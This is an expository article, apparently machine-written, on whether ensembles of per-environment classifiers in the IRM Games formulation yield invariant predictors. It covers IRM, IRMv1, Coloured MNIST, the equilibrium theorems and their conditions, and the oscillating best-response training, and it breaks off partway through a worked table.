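# Can ensembles of per-environment classifiers yield invariant predictors under invariant risk minimisation?

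## Environments, invariant predictors and invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources, with the aim that the model will also work on new sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it because ordinary training picks up any pattern that lowers the error on the training data, including patterns that exist only because of how someone collected the data. The goal of IRM is to find features on which the same classifier is the best choice in every source. This is a hard optimisation problem, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) proposed another way to approach it. Each source has its own classifier, the prediction is the average of the classifiers, and the sources take turns to adjust them, like players in a game. The question here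 is whether such an average solves the IRM problem, and under what conditions.

### Learning from several environments

A standard example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network learns to associate green with cows and then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. A cow's shape is related to the label "cow" in the same way in both countries, but the background is not. This difference is useful evidence about which feature is stable, but it is lost when the data are pooled and shuffled, as is common practice.

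Each such source is an environment, a supply of examples with its own probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. The environments share one prediction task. The risk of a predictor f in environment e, written Rᵉ(f), is its expected loss there, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the examples and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. The ideal is a low risk in the worst environment that could occur, but no data are available for most possible environments. A spurious feature, such as the green background, is one whose relation to the label changes between environments.

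Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small regression example. The input X₁ is Gaussian with variance σ², and the target Y equals X₁ plus independent noise, also of variance σ². A second input X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1, so X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best prediction from X₁ alone is Y = X₁ in both. The best prediction from both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM will give X₂ a large weight because this reduces the mean squared error to below 1, compared with 10 and 20 for X₁ alone. But if something in a new environment fixes X₂ at, say, a million, the ERM predictor is useless, while Y = X₁ works as well as before.

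The preference for X₁ comes from a view about causation. A structural equation model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise, and an intervention replaces one or more of these equations, producing a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention valid if it creates no causal loops, leaves the mean of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of Y given those causes within a finite range. Valid interventions can change the relation between Y and its effects almost arbitrarily, but they preserve the relation between Y and its causes. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid environments exactly when it predicts from the direct causes of Y and nothing else.

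The idea is older than IRM. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) relates it to two other pieces of work. The philosopher James Woodward holds that a generalisation is causal if it stays the same under some suitable range of interventions. A statistical procedure by Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen looks for the input variables whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. The procedure chooses among variables already measured and named. It is of little use when the inputs are pixels, since nobody supposes that one pixel causes another, so IRM has to learn the features as well.

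### The IRM problem

To do that, IRM splits the predictor in two. A representation Φ turns an input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction ("classifier" covers regression too). The complete predictor, w∘Φ, applies Φ first, then w. It is an invariant predictor if, in every training environment, no other classifier applied to Φ has lower risk than w.

When the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the usual choices, and the form of w is unrestricted, the condition holds exactly when examples with the same features have the same average label in every environment where those features occur. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves this for regression and binary classification.

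The IRM problem is then:

> minimise over Φ and w:  Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)
>
> subject to:  w ∈ argmin over w′ of Rᵉ(w′∘Φ), for every training environment e

The first line is the total training loss, which ERM also minimises. The second line is the constraint. It requires w, with Φ held fixed, to be in the "argmin", the set of classifiers with the lowest risk, for every environment. Without this constraint, the problem is just ERM. The loss is also needed, because the constraint alone would allow predictors that are invariant but useless. For example, Φ could map every input to the same constant, and if the average label is the same in every environment, the same constant guess would then be the best available in all of them.

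The problem is difficult because one optimisation problem sits inside another. Checking whether a candidate Φ is admissible requires finding the set of best classifiers on it for each environment and seeing whether these sets share a classifier. Any change to Φ changes all of those inner problems. Most representations have no common classifier, so a training algorithm cannot simply start from an admissible Φ and improve it in small steps. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that two-level problems become much harder still when the inner problem has several solutions.

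### IRMv1, the usual approximation

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They first consider the distance between w and the best classifier for environment e, which fails in the regression example. Suppose the representation passes on X₁ together with X₂ multiplied by a factor c. As c approaches zero, the representation gets closer to the right answer, but each environment's best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight on X₂, so the penalty grows without limit. It then drops to zero when c is exactly zero, a point that no gradient method will find.

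They measure instead how far w is from satisfying the first-order condition for a minimum, which varies smoothly. A loophole remains. One can scale the features down and the classifier up by the same factor, which leaves every prediction unchanged and drives the penalty towards zero. The way to close it is to fix the classifier once and for all and train only Φ. For linear classifiers a single fixed number is enough, and they choose 1. The result is IRMv1:

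> minimise over Φ:  Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is now the whole predictor. The slope shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in environment e. If the slope is zero in every environment, no such rescaling would lower the risk in any of them. The number λ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

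In the regression example, a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ under squared error has zero slope when σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0. This must hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket is zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Two environments therefore leave only the useless predictor 0 and the causal predictor X₁, and minimising the loss term selects X₁.

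The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues prove covers only linear models and requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation (roughly, how many independent features it keeps). With ten inputs and rank five, that is more than seven environments. They could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models. IRMv1 is also a looser test than IRM, because it checks only whether rescaling the classifier would reduce the error in any environment, whereas IRM checks whether any different classifier would. Kamath and colleagues show that every invariant predictor passes IRMv1, but non-invariant predictors can pass too, and IRMv1 sometimes selects one of those instead.

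### Coloured MNIST

Most experiments in this line of work use a task that Arjovsky and colleagues built in three steps from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels flip. The flipped label is now the correct answer, so shape agrees with the label in only 75% of the images.
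3. Each image gets a colour that copies the final label (red for 1, green for 0), except that the colour flips with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The accuracy of two simple rules follows directly, if the two training environments are of equal size.

| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Both together | Test environment |
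|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour alone | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Go by shape alone, without error | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Combining colour and shape does not raise accuracy above the 85% that colour gives alone. When the two features point to different labels in the pooled training data, colour is right almost twice as often (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75), so the most accurate rule always follows colour. ERM should therefore learn this rule. Ahuja and colleagues trained ERM on 30,000 images per environment and measured accuracies of 84.9% in training and 10.5% at test, almost exactly those of the colour rule. Arjovsky and colleagues had found 87.4% and 17.1%. Their training accuracy is higher than colour alone can give, which suggests that their network had also memorised some of the flipped labels. Their IRMv1 model reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, not far below a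 network that saw only greyscale images (73.5% and 73.0%).

In both training environments, the best guess from colour is to follow the colour. Only the confidence that guess warrants differs, at 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. If the loss counted only right and wrong answers, the colour rule would be optimal in both environments and would pass as invariant. It fails the test because cross-entropy also scores the predicted probability. The only evidence against colour is therefore the gap of ten percentage points between the two probabilities, and a training method has to be sensitive to that gap to reject the colour rule.

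The task is also very artificial, and success on it has not carried over well to other tasks. Lopez-Paz, who co-invented IRM, writes that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited".

### Nash equilibrium and best response

The game formulation uses two ideas from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A best response is a player's best choice given the others' current choices.

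Suppose two flatmates each have a heating dial, and the flat's temperature is the average of the two settings. Both want 21 degrees. The first flatmate's dial is at 25 and the second's is at 15, so the flat is at 20. The first flatmate's best response is to turn hers up to 27, which brings the flat to 21. Neither then has any reason to change their dial, so 27 and 15 is a Nash equilibrium. So is any other pair that adds up to 42, whether or not the two settings are equal.

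Now suppose she wants 20 degrees and he wants 22, with both dials at 21. She turns hers down to 19, he turns his up to 25, she goes to 15 and he goes to 29. The dials keep moving apart while the temperature jumps between 20 and 22, and no equilibrium exists. If the dials only go from 10 to 30, she ends up at 10, he is stuck at 30, and the flat stays at 20 degrees. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better alone, but the temperature suits only her.

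Letting players take turns like this is called best-response dynamics. It is easy to program, but it can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that it has no general guarantee of reaching one in games with continuous choices.

Each environment can train its own classifier by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on its own data, but averaging the resulting classifiers achieves little. Using colour alone, the best classifier for the first environment of Coloured MNIST gives the label that matches the colour a probability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1), and the best one for the second gives it 90% (9 to 1). Averaging their log-odds gives odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%, which is optimal in neither environment. In the ensemble game, the environments take turns adjusting their own classifiers, each to lower the loss of the average on its own data. This may not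 make the average optimal for all of them, because the process may never settle, or may settle on an average that suits only one environment. Even an average that is optimal in every training environment could rely on a feature whose relationship to the label changes in a new environment.

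## The ensemble game and its equivalence to invariant prediction

Averaging separately trained classifiers fails even in a small regression problem. Suppose a linear rule aX₁ + bX₂ predicts a label Y from two uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, under squared error. X₁ is a cause of Y, and its best coefficient is 1 in both training environments. X₂ is spurious, and its best coefficient is 0.9 in the first environment and −0.4 in the second. Because the features are uncorrelated, we can consider each coefficient separately. Moving a coefficient away from its best value raises the mean squared error by the square of the distance moved.

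Separate training gives the coefficients (1, 0.9) in the first environment and (1, −0.4) in the second, and their average is (1, 0.25). The averaged spurious coefficient is 0.65 away from its best value in each environment, so the average is optimal in neither and adds 0.42 to the mean squared error in both. ERM on pooled data with equal numbers of examples from each environment would also give 0.25. In a new environment where the best coefficient of X₂ is −2, this predictor has an extra error of 5.1, compared with 4 for a predictor that ignores X₂.

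This result does not depend on the particular numbers. If each environment has a single best classifier, the average can be optimal in all of them only if those classifiers are already identical, in which case averaging them changes nothing.

### The ensemble game

The ensemble game changes what each classifier is trained for. Suppose there are m training environments and a class H of permitted classifiers, for example all linear ones. Every environment sees the same representation Φ. Environment e is a player, and its action is to choose a classifier wₑ from H. The ensemble predictor applies the average of the chosen classifiers to the features:

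> w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ) / m

The loss of player e is Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), the risk of the average classifier w̄ on e's own data, so wₑ affects this loss only through its contribution to the average. In classification, each wₑ gives every class a score, and the game averages these scores across players before softmax turns them into probabilities.

Ahuja and colleagues replace the constraint of IRM with the requirement that the choices w₁, …, wₘ form a Nash equilibrium for the given Φ. Writing Sₑ for the sum of the classifiers of all environments other than e, the problem becomes:

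> minimise over Φ and w₁, …, wₘ:  Σₑ Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ)
>
> subject to:  wₑ ∈ argmin over v in H of Rᵉ( ((v + Sₑ)/m) ∘ Φ ), for every training environment e

The objective is the same as in IRM, but in the constraint each environment has its own classifier and solves its own minimisation with the others' classifiers held fixed. The problem still has two levels, since changing Φ changes the environments' game.

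The ensemble game is easily confused with averaging separately trained classifiers. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes each environment's predictor as "trained to be optimal in each environment", with the ensemble formed from all of them. That wording also fits the failed average (1, 0.25), although the accompanying formula correctly places the whole ensemble inside each environment's loss.

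Ahuja and colleagues list as an advantage of their formulation that the ensemble "automatically enforces invariance across environments", and their companion paper, *On the Equivalence of Bi-Level Optimization and Game-Theoretic Formulations* (2020), repeats the phrase. The claim is true only in the weak sense that every environment uses the same predictor, which is also true in the failed example and of any model trained by ERM. The equilibrium condition has to ensure that this shared classifier is also the best one for each environment.

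### Theorem 1 and its proof

The central result needs one assumption, which Ahuja and colleagues call affine closure. It means that if two classifiers belong to H, so do their sum and any multiple of either. Their Theorem 1 can then be put as follows.

> If H has affine closure, then for every representation Φ, the classifiers w₁, …, wₘ are a Nash equilibrium exactly when their average w̄ is a best classifier on Φ in every training environment.

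The proof has two directions, both by contradiction.

**From invariance to equilibrium.** Suppose w̄ is optimal on Φ in every environment, but some environment e could lower its loss by switching from wₑ to another classifier v. The average would then become (v + Sₑ)/m, which is in H by affine closure and has a lower risk in e than w̄. This contradicts the optimality of w̄ in e, so no such v exists.

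**From equilibrium to invariance.** Suppose the choices are an equilibrium, but w̄ is not optimal in some environment e. Then H contains a classifier w′ with a lower risk in e. Environment e can bring the average to exactly w′ by playing

> m·w′ − Sₑ

because the other classifiers cancel: (m·w′ − Sₑ + Sₑ)/m = w′. By affine closure this action is available. Environment e would therefore gain by deviating, which contradicts the assumption that the choices were an equilibrium.

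The second direction, from equilibrium to invariance, is the decisive one. Each environment controls only one classifier in the average, but it can choose that classifier to offset the others and make the average equal any classifier. So if no such change would lower its risk, the average is already the best classifier for that environment. At an equilibrium this holds for every environment, so the average is by definition an invariant predictor.

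In the two-feature example, the spurious coefficients are 0.9 and −0.4. The first environment can bring the average to 0.9 by playing 2 × 0.9 − (−0.4) = 2.2. The second environment then brings it to −0.4 by playing 2 × (−0.4) − 2.2 = −3. The average cannot equal both 0.9 and −0.4, so there is no equilibrium when both features are available and the coefficients are unbounded.

Now let Φ drop X₂ and keep only X₁. If the environments choose the coefficients a₁ and a₂, the extra error in either environment is ((a₁ + a₂)/2 − 1)². This is zero whenever the two coefficients average to 1, and then neither environment can improve on it. The pairs (1, 1), (3, −1) and (50, −48) are therefore all equilibria, and all give the same ensemble predictor, Y = X₁. Because the individual classifiers at an equilibrium can differ so much from the ensemble predictor, inspecting them one by one reveals little about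 it.

The equivalence does not require equal weights. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020), in *Linear Regression Games*, add the classifiers instead of averaging them, and the same proof works without the factor m. Any fixed nonzero weights would do, since an environment with zero weight could not change the ensemble.

The theorem also covers any finite number of environments and nonlinear representations, and its proof uses neither convexity nor gradients. It holds for any loss, so defects in the loss can carry over to the equilibria. With a loss that only counts errors, for instance, classifiers whose average predicts from colour would be an equilibrium on Coloured MNIST.

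The game and IRM have the same solutions because their constraints describe the same set of predictors and their objectives are the same. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues for new environments carries over to the game when classifiers and representations are linear. This is correct, but all the conditions of the guarantee carry over too, including the required number of sufficiently different training environments. Theorem 1 itself establishes only that an equilibrium predictor is invariant across the training environments.

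The theorem also does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. If no classifier is optimal on Φ in all environments, the game on that Φ has no equilibrium, and the theorem holds because the two sets it equates are both empty. Ahuja and colleagues consider a case where such a classifier and an equilibrium both exist. Labels are generated as Y = g(X_S) + noise, where S is the set of causal features, g is the same function in every environment, and the noise has mean zero and is independent of the causal features. If Φ keeps only the causal features, g is the best classifier under squared error in every environment, and any classifiers in H that average to g form an equilibrium.

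A player's loss must be the risk of the ensemble predictor and nothing else, a requirement that is easy to overlook because it is part of the game's definition. Suppose that, in the two-feature example, each environment's loss also includes a small penalty on its own classifier, equal to 0.01 times the square of its coefficient on X₂. An equilibrium now exists in which the ensemble still uses X₂. The environments play coefficients of about 32.7 and −32.3, and the average is 0.245. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the average approaches 0.25, the same value that separate training and ERM reached. The penalty creates an equilibrium without making the environments agree on a coefficient, so the equilibrium is not invariant. Such penalties are routine in neural-network training, and Ahuja and colleagues use one in their image experiments.

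### Which classifiers satisfy affine closure

Affine closure, as defined, makes the class H a vector space. The proof uses slightly less, only that H is closed under affine combinations, which are those whose weights add up to 1. The weights on the classifiers add up to 1 in w̄, and also in m·w′ − Sₑ, since m − (m − 1) = 1. The name therefore fits what the proof needs better than it fits the stated definition. Requiring H to contain only the averages of its members would not be enough, because the deviation m·w′ − Sₑ has negative weights.

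Ahuja and colleagues give five examples of classes that they consider suitable:

- linear classifiers, and polynomials;
- kernel classifiers, whose functions belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a vector space by definition;
- boosted ensembles, which are weighted sums of simple "weak" classifiers, if the number of weak classifiers is unlimited;
- the functions in an Lᵖ space, meaning those for which the integral of |f|ᵖ is finite;
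- neural networks of arbitrary depth with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Unlimited size matters in the boosting case. If each classifier in H could combine at most 100 weak classifiers, the sum of two could need 200 and fall outside H. It also matters that the game averages scores rather than probabilities. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if a game with two environments averaged them and one player's classifier gave an example 10%, the other player could not raise the average above 55%, and so could not reach every w′.

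For ReLU networks, Ahuja and colleagues rely on a theorem that such networks can approximate any function in L¹ on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. This does not guarantee that the sum of two networks is another network in the class, so they adapt the proof rather than claim affine closure outright. Each direction begins with a strict inequality, in which some classifier has a lower risk than w̄ by a definite amount. A network that approximates this classifier closely enough also has a lower risk than w̄, and the contradiction follows as before. This also requires that a small change in the scores causes only a small change in the loss, which holds for cross-entropy because its slope with respect to the score is never larger than 1 in absolute value.

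This detour is unnecessary if neither the depth nor the width of the networks is limited, because affine closure then holds exactly. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that any weighted sum of ReLU networks is exactly a ReLU network. One runs the networks side by side, pads the shallower ones with layers that pass their values through unchanged, and takes the weighted sum in the final layer. The resulting network is as deep as the deepest of them and at most twice their combined width.

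In practice, however, one fixes a network's size before training, and affine closure then fails. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that, for all activation functions in common use, the set of functions that networks of a fixed architecture can compute is not convex. The set therefore contains functions whose average no network of that architecture can compute. Allowing approximation does not obviously help. For ReLU and sigmoid units, among others, they show that the set remains non-convex even if one adds every function within a given distance of it, however large.

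With such a class, both directions of Theorem 1 can fail. Environment e may be unable to play m·w′ − Sₑ, so the choices can be an equilibrium even though H contains a better classifier for e. Conversely, a classifier that is the best in H for every environment need not give an equilibrium, because a deviation can produce an average outside H that predicts better than anything in it. The per-environment classifiers in the image experiments are networks with two hidden layers of 390 units each. For them, the theorem is only a guide to what the game should find if the networks are flexible enough.

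### Equilibria with bounded weights, and mixed equilibria

Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the game has a Nash equilibrium for every representation. H must consist of linear classifiers whose weight vectors lie in a closed, bounded and convex set with a non-empty interior, such as all vectors with entries between −2 and 2. The loss must be continuous and convex in the weights, as squared error and two-class cross-entropy are. If every environment's equilibrium weights also lie in the interior of the set, the ensemble predictor is invariant among all linear classifiers.

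The first part follows from a 1952 result by Gérard Debreu. An equilibrium exists if each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set and has a payoff that is continuous in all the choices and concave in the player's own. The average w̄ is a linear function of each environment's weights, so a loss that is convex in w̄ is also convex in those weights. The payoff is the negative of the loss, so it is concave in them.

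The second part cannot assume affine closure, because multiplying a bounded classifier's weight vector by a large enough number takes it out of the set. Suppose environment e's best reply lies in the interior of the set. It is then at least as good as every nearby weight vector. For a convex loss, such a local minimum is also a minimum over all weight vectors, so environment e would choose the same weights without the bounds. If this is true of every environment, their choices are also an equilibrium of the unbounded game, to which Theorem 1 applies.

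The same statement also shows how limited the benefit of guaranteeing an equilibrium is. If the environments have no common best classifier on Φ, every equilibrium of the bounded game has at least one environment at its limit. In the two-feature example with coefficients restricted to between −2 and 2, the first environment ends at 2 on the spurious feature and the second at −2. The average is 0, but given access to both features, the first environment would still do better with an average of 0.9 and the second with −0.4. The choices are an equilibrium only because neither environment can go further. The average equals the desirable value here because the two best coefficients have opposite signs. If they had been 0.9 and 0.4, the environments would have ended at 2 and −1.2, with an average of 0.4, which is best only for the second environment.

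However, a predictor can be invariant even when weights are at the limit. If Φ passes on only X₁, for example, the coefficients 2 and 0 average to 1 and give the invariant predictor, although the first environment's coefficient is at its limit. Ahuja and colleagues left open what determines whether equilibria lie in the interior or at the boundary. In a later paper on regression, they answer this for two environments under further assumptions, showing that a feature's coefficients can both lie in the interior only if its best coefficient is the same in both environments.

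Theorem 3 is about linear classifiers. For neural networks, the loss is generally not convex in the weights, so Debreu's result no longer applies and the game may have no pure equilibrium, the usual kind. In an appendix, Ahuja and colleagues turn to mixed equilibria, in which each player chooses a probability distribution over its actions and no player can lower its expected loss by changing its own distribution. Their Theorem 4 covers classifiers that are continuous functions with parameters in a closed and bounded set, such as ReLU networks with a lower and an upper limit on each weight. A theorem published by Irving Glicksberg, also in 1952, guarantees that such a game has a mixed equilibrium and does not require convexity.

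The drawback is that each environment's network is now drawn at random instead of fixed. Theorem 4 does not establish that the resulting ensemble predictor is invariant. Theorem 1 does not establish this either, because it covers only pure equilibria and requires affine closure, which bounded networks of a fixed size lack. The guarantee concerns only the expected loss, so in any single draw the ensemble average may be far from the best classifier for a given environment. Randomising also has no advantage with linear classifiers and a convex loss, where the theory is otherwise strongest, because a player can always replace randomly chosen weights with their mean without raising its expected loss. Mixed equilibria become useful for networks because the average of several networks may not itself be a network the player can choose.

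### Fixing the representation to the identity

Theorem 2 is the basis for F-IRM, the simpler of the two versions of the game, in which Φ stays fixed. The obvious choice for Φ is the identity, which passes on the whole input unchanged. Ahuja and colleagues read the theorem as showing that this choice is enough to recover every invariant predictor that a search over representations could find, so that one "can simply fix" Φ to the identity and play the game.

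The theorem assumes that every permitted representation is differentiable, stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and is invertible, so that the input can be reconstructed from the features. Inputs and features must have the same number of dimensions. The classifiers may be any functions in Lᵖ, and at least one permitted representation must have an invariant predictor in Lᵖ. Under these conditions, three sets are the same: the invariant predictors in Lᵖ obtainable from any permitted representation, the invariant predictors on the identity representation, and the predictors given by equilibria of the game on the identity representation.

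The proof depends on the inverse of Φ. Suppose w∘Φ is an invariant predictor, but some classifier w′ on the raw input has a lower risk in environment e. The classifier w′∘Φ⁻¹ reconstructs the input from the features of Φ and applies w′ to it, so it has the same risk as w′. Then w is not the best classifier on Φ in environment e, which contradicts the invariance of w∘Φ. The limit on stretching ensures that w′∘Φ⁻¹ is in Lᵖ and therefore a permitted classifier. A similar argument proves the converse.

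IRM uses a representation to discard part of the input, which an invertible Φ cannot do. In the cow and camel example, Φ should keep the animal's shape and discard the background. The photograph cannot be reconstructed from the shape alone, so this Φ is not invertible and the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover a Φ that drops X₂ in the two-feature example. It compares only different encodings of the complete input, and the choice of encoding makes no difference when classifiers are unrestricted.

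When the representation is the identity, the features are the whole input, and the condition that an invariant predictor exists becomes very demanding. Under squared error, the average label given the whole input must be the same in every environment. Under cross-entropy, by Lopez-Paz's condition, the label must be independent of the environment given the input.

The following is an inference from these results that Ahuja and colleagues do not state. If the label depends on the full input differently in two training environments, for inputs that occur in both, then no invariant predictor exists on the identity. None exists on any other invertible representation either, because it retains the same information. The set that Theorem 2 requires to be non-empty is therefore empty, so the theorem does not apply, and by Theorem 1 the game on the identity has no equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues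 later proved the corresponding statement directly for linear regression. With Φ fixed to the identity and no limits on the weights, an equilibrium exists only if the environments have the same best coefficients.

Coloured MNIST is a case of this kind. In a red image of a digit from 5 to 9, shape and colour both point to label 1. Shape alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and colour multiplies the odds by 4 in the first training environment and by 9 in the second. The probability of label 1 is therefore 12/13 (about 92%) in the first environment and 27/28 (about 96%) in the second. For a green image of the same digit, it is about 43% in the first and 25% in the second. Because the correct probability for the same image differs between the two environments, the game on the full image has no equilibrium with unrestricted classifiers and cross-entropy. Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless ran F-IRM on this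 task, and Theorem 2 cannot explain its accuracy there.

If the label depends on the full input in the same way in every environment, Theorem 2 applies but adds little. ERM with unrestricted classifiers and enough data would find the same predictor, because pooling environments that agree about the label for each input does not change the best prediction. In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja and colleagues say that ERM, IRM and the game should all perform well in the linear version of this situation. In the degenerate case where no input occurs in more than one environment, a single unrestricted classifier can be optimal in all of them by treating each environment's inputs differently, and so satisfy the definition of an invariant predictor without having found a relationship that is stable across environments.

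In their appendix, Ahuja and colleagues argue that the game on the identity does recover the causal predictor when Y = g(X_S) + noise. Their calculation takes an arbitrary predictor h of the full input and splits its mean squared error into two parts:

> E[(Y − h)²] = E[(g − h)²] + E[noise²]

If this is right, h = g is the best choice, and the other features don't help. But expanding the square also produces the term 2·E[(g − h)·noise], which vanishes only if the noise is uncorrelated with g − h. The stated assumption is that the noise is independent of the causal features, but h may use every feature. The step therefore needs a stronger assumption, for example that the noise is independent of the whole input. That independence rules out features that are effects of the label Y, since they carry information about the noise in Y.

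The regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues meets the stated assumption but contradicts the conclusion. In it, the noise in Y is independent of X₁, but using X₂, an effect of Y, greatly reduces the error. If the representation is the identity, either environment would therefore deviate from the causal predictor.

In a second case in the same appendix, the causal features are hidden, and the model sees only an invertible mixture of them and other variables, much as pixels mix shape, colour and lighting. The proposed solution undoes the mixture, keeps the causal variables and applies g to them. Since Φ is the identity, the classifier must do all of this itself, including discarding the other variables. The game does not force a classifier to discard a variable that would lower its environment's loss, so this argument also works only if the other variables add no information about the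 label beyond what the causal variables provide.

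## Coloured images: oscillating training and the stopping rule

Theorem 1 does not provide a way to find an equilibrium of the ensemble game. Ahuja and colleagues chose best-response training because it is simple and widely used, although it has no guarantees. They tested it on four sets of artificial images, and it did not converge. The ensemble predictor's accuracy rose at first and then oscillated, and each published result for the game comes from a model that they stopped training at a chosen point in the oscillation.

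### The algorithm line by line

Each environment has its own neural network as its classifier. With two environments, one round of training goes as follows.

1. Set the representation Φ. In F-IRM, Φ is always the identity, so the classifiers see the raw image. In V-IRM, Φ is a further network, which takes one gradient step to lower the total loss Σₑ Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) while every classifier stands still.
2. Environment 1 takes one gradient step on its own classifier w₁ to lower R¹(w̄∘Φ), the loss of the ensemble on its own data. Φ and w₂ stand still.
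3. Environment 2 does the same with w₂ and R²(w̄∘Φ).
4. Recompute the average w̄ and return to step 1, unless the stopping rule ends the run.

The general algorithm allows several passes through steps 2 and 3 before Φ is updated again, but the experiments used one. *FL Games* (2022), a later adaptation to data spread over many devices, also describes V-IRM as a fixed cyclic order in which only one player may move at a time. The algorithm printed by Ahuja and colleagues differs slightly, because it recomputes the average only after all the environments have moved, so each responds to the previous round's average. Their appendix, however, describes the environments as moving strictly in turn.

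Each of these steps, on a batch of 256 images, only moves w₁ towards a best response. Reaching a best response would mean training w₁ until no further change to it could lower environment 1's loss.

F-IRM differs little from ERM. If every step lowered the total loss, F-IRM would be ERM with a network made of two halves whose scores are averaged. On any single image, both classifiers receive the same correction up to a constant factor, namely the correct label minus the probability that the ensemble gave it. They develop differently only because w₁ learns from the images of environment 1 and w₂ from those of environment 2.

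### The representation update in V-IRM

V-IRM is the version closer to the IRM problem, because a learned Φ, unlike the identity, can discard colour. But its update of Φ lowers the sum of the environments' losses, as ERM does, and has no term that compares the environments or measures whether they share a best classifier.

The game is meant to solve a problem whose constraint requires agreement between the environments, but the algorithm never tests whether Φ satisfies that constraint. It holds the current classifiers fixed when it updates Φ, so it doesn't account for how the environments would respond to the new Φ or whether their game would have an equilibrium.

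The two-feature regression example shows the consequence. The best coefficient of the spurious feature X₂ is 0.9 in one environment and −0.4 in the other. Suppose Φ passes on X₁ together with X₂ multiplied by a number c, and the average classifier gives this second feature the weight b. The ensemble's coefficient on X₂ is then cb, and X₂ contributes

> (cb − 0.9)² + (cb + 0.4)²

to the total loss. This is lowest at cb = 0.25, the coefficient that ERM finds. The update of Φ changes c with b held fixed, so it pushes the ensemble towards the ERM answer.

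The right representation has c = 0, but training would not stay there even if it started there. At c = 0, the slope of the total loss in c is −b, so a gradient step moves c away from zero unless b is also zero. X₂ no longer reaches the environments, so b has no effect on their losses, and minimising those losses does not bring b to zero.

Any pressure towards invariance in V-IRM must therefore come indirectly, from the environments' own steps. While these steps move the weight on colour back and forth, Φ receives a steadier signal about shape than about colour, which might lead it to rely more on shape. Ahuja and colleagues do not claim or test this.

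### How the oscillation works

To show the oscillation clearly, Ahuja and colleagues plotted a run of F-IRM on Coloured Fashion MNIST, a version of the coloured-digit task that uses pictures of clothing and footwear. Each classifier took five gradient steps per turn in this run, compared with one in the runs that produced the published accuracies. After an initial rise, the ensemble's training accuracy alternated between about 88% and about 75%. Its predictions correlated strongly with colour when accuracy was at the higher level and hardly at all when it was at the lower one. The individual predictions of the two classifiers correlated with colour in opposite directions. The plots for the other datasets and for V-IRM show the same pattern.

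Their explanation treats each classifier's score as the sum of a part that depends on colour and a part that does not. When the ensemble relies heavily on colour, it gets most images right, and its large errors are on images whose colour indicates the wrong label. If environment 1 is updated next, where colour is wrong in 20% of the images, these errors push w₁ against colour, and the ensemble relies on colour less. Environment 2 is then updated. Colour is wrong in only 10% of its images, so using colour helps more there, and the update pushes w₂ back towards colour. The ensemble returns roughly to where it was, and the cycle repeats.

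The oscillation is weak at first because the pull towards colour is much stronger than the opposing pull. As the ensemble learns to classify most images correctly by colour, the pull towards colour weakens, while w₁ keeps accumulating weight in the opposite direction.

A calculation with full best responses accounts for part of this. Take colour alone, and measure each classifier's reliance on it in log-odds. The best odds are 4 to 1 for environment 1 (a log-odds score of 1.39) and 9 to 1 for environment 2 (2.20). If both classifiers start at 2.20, the game proceeds like this:

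| Move | w₁ | w₂ | Average | Probability given to the label that matches the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Environment 1 | 0.58 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Environment 2 | 0.58 | 3.82 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Environment 1 | −1.05 | 3.82 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Environment 2 | −1.05 | 5.44 | 2.20 | 90% |

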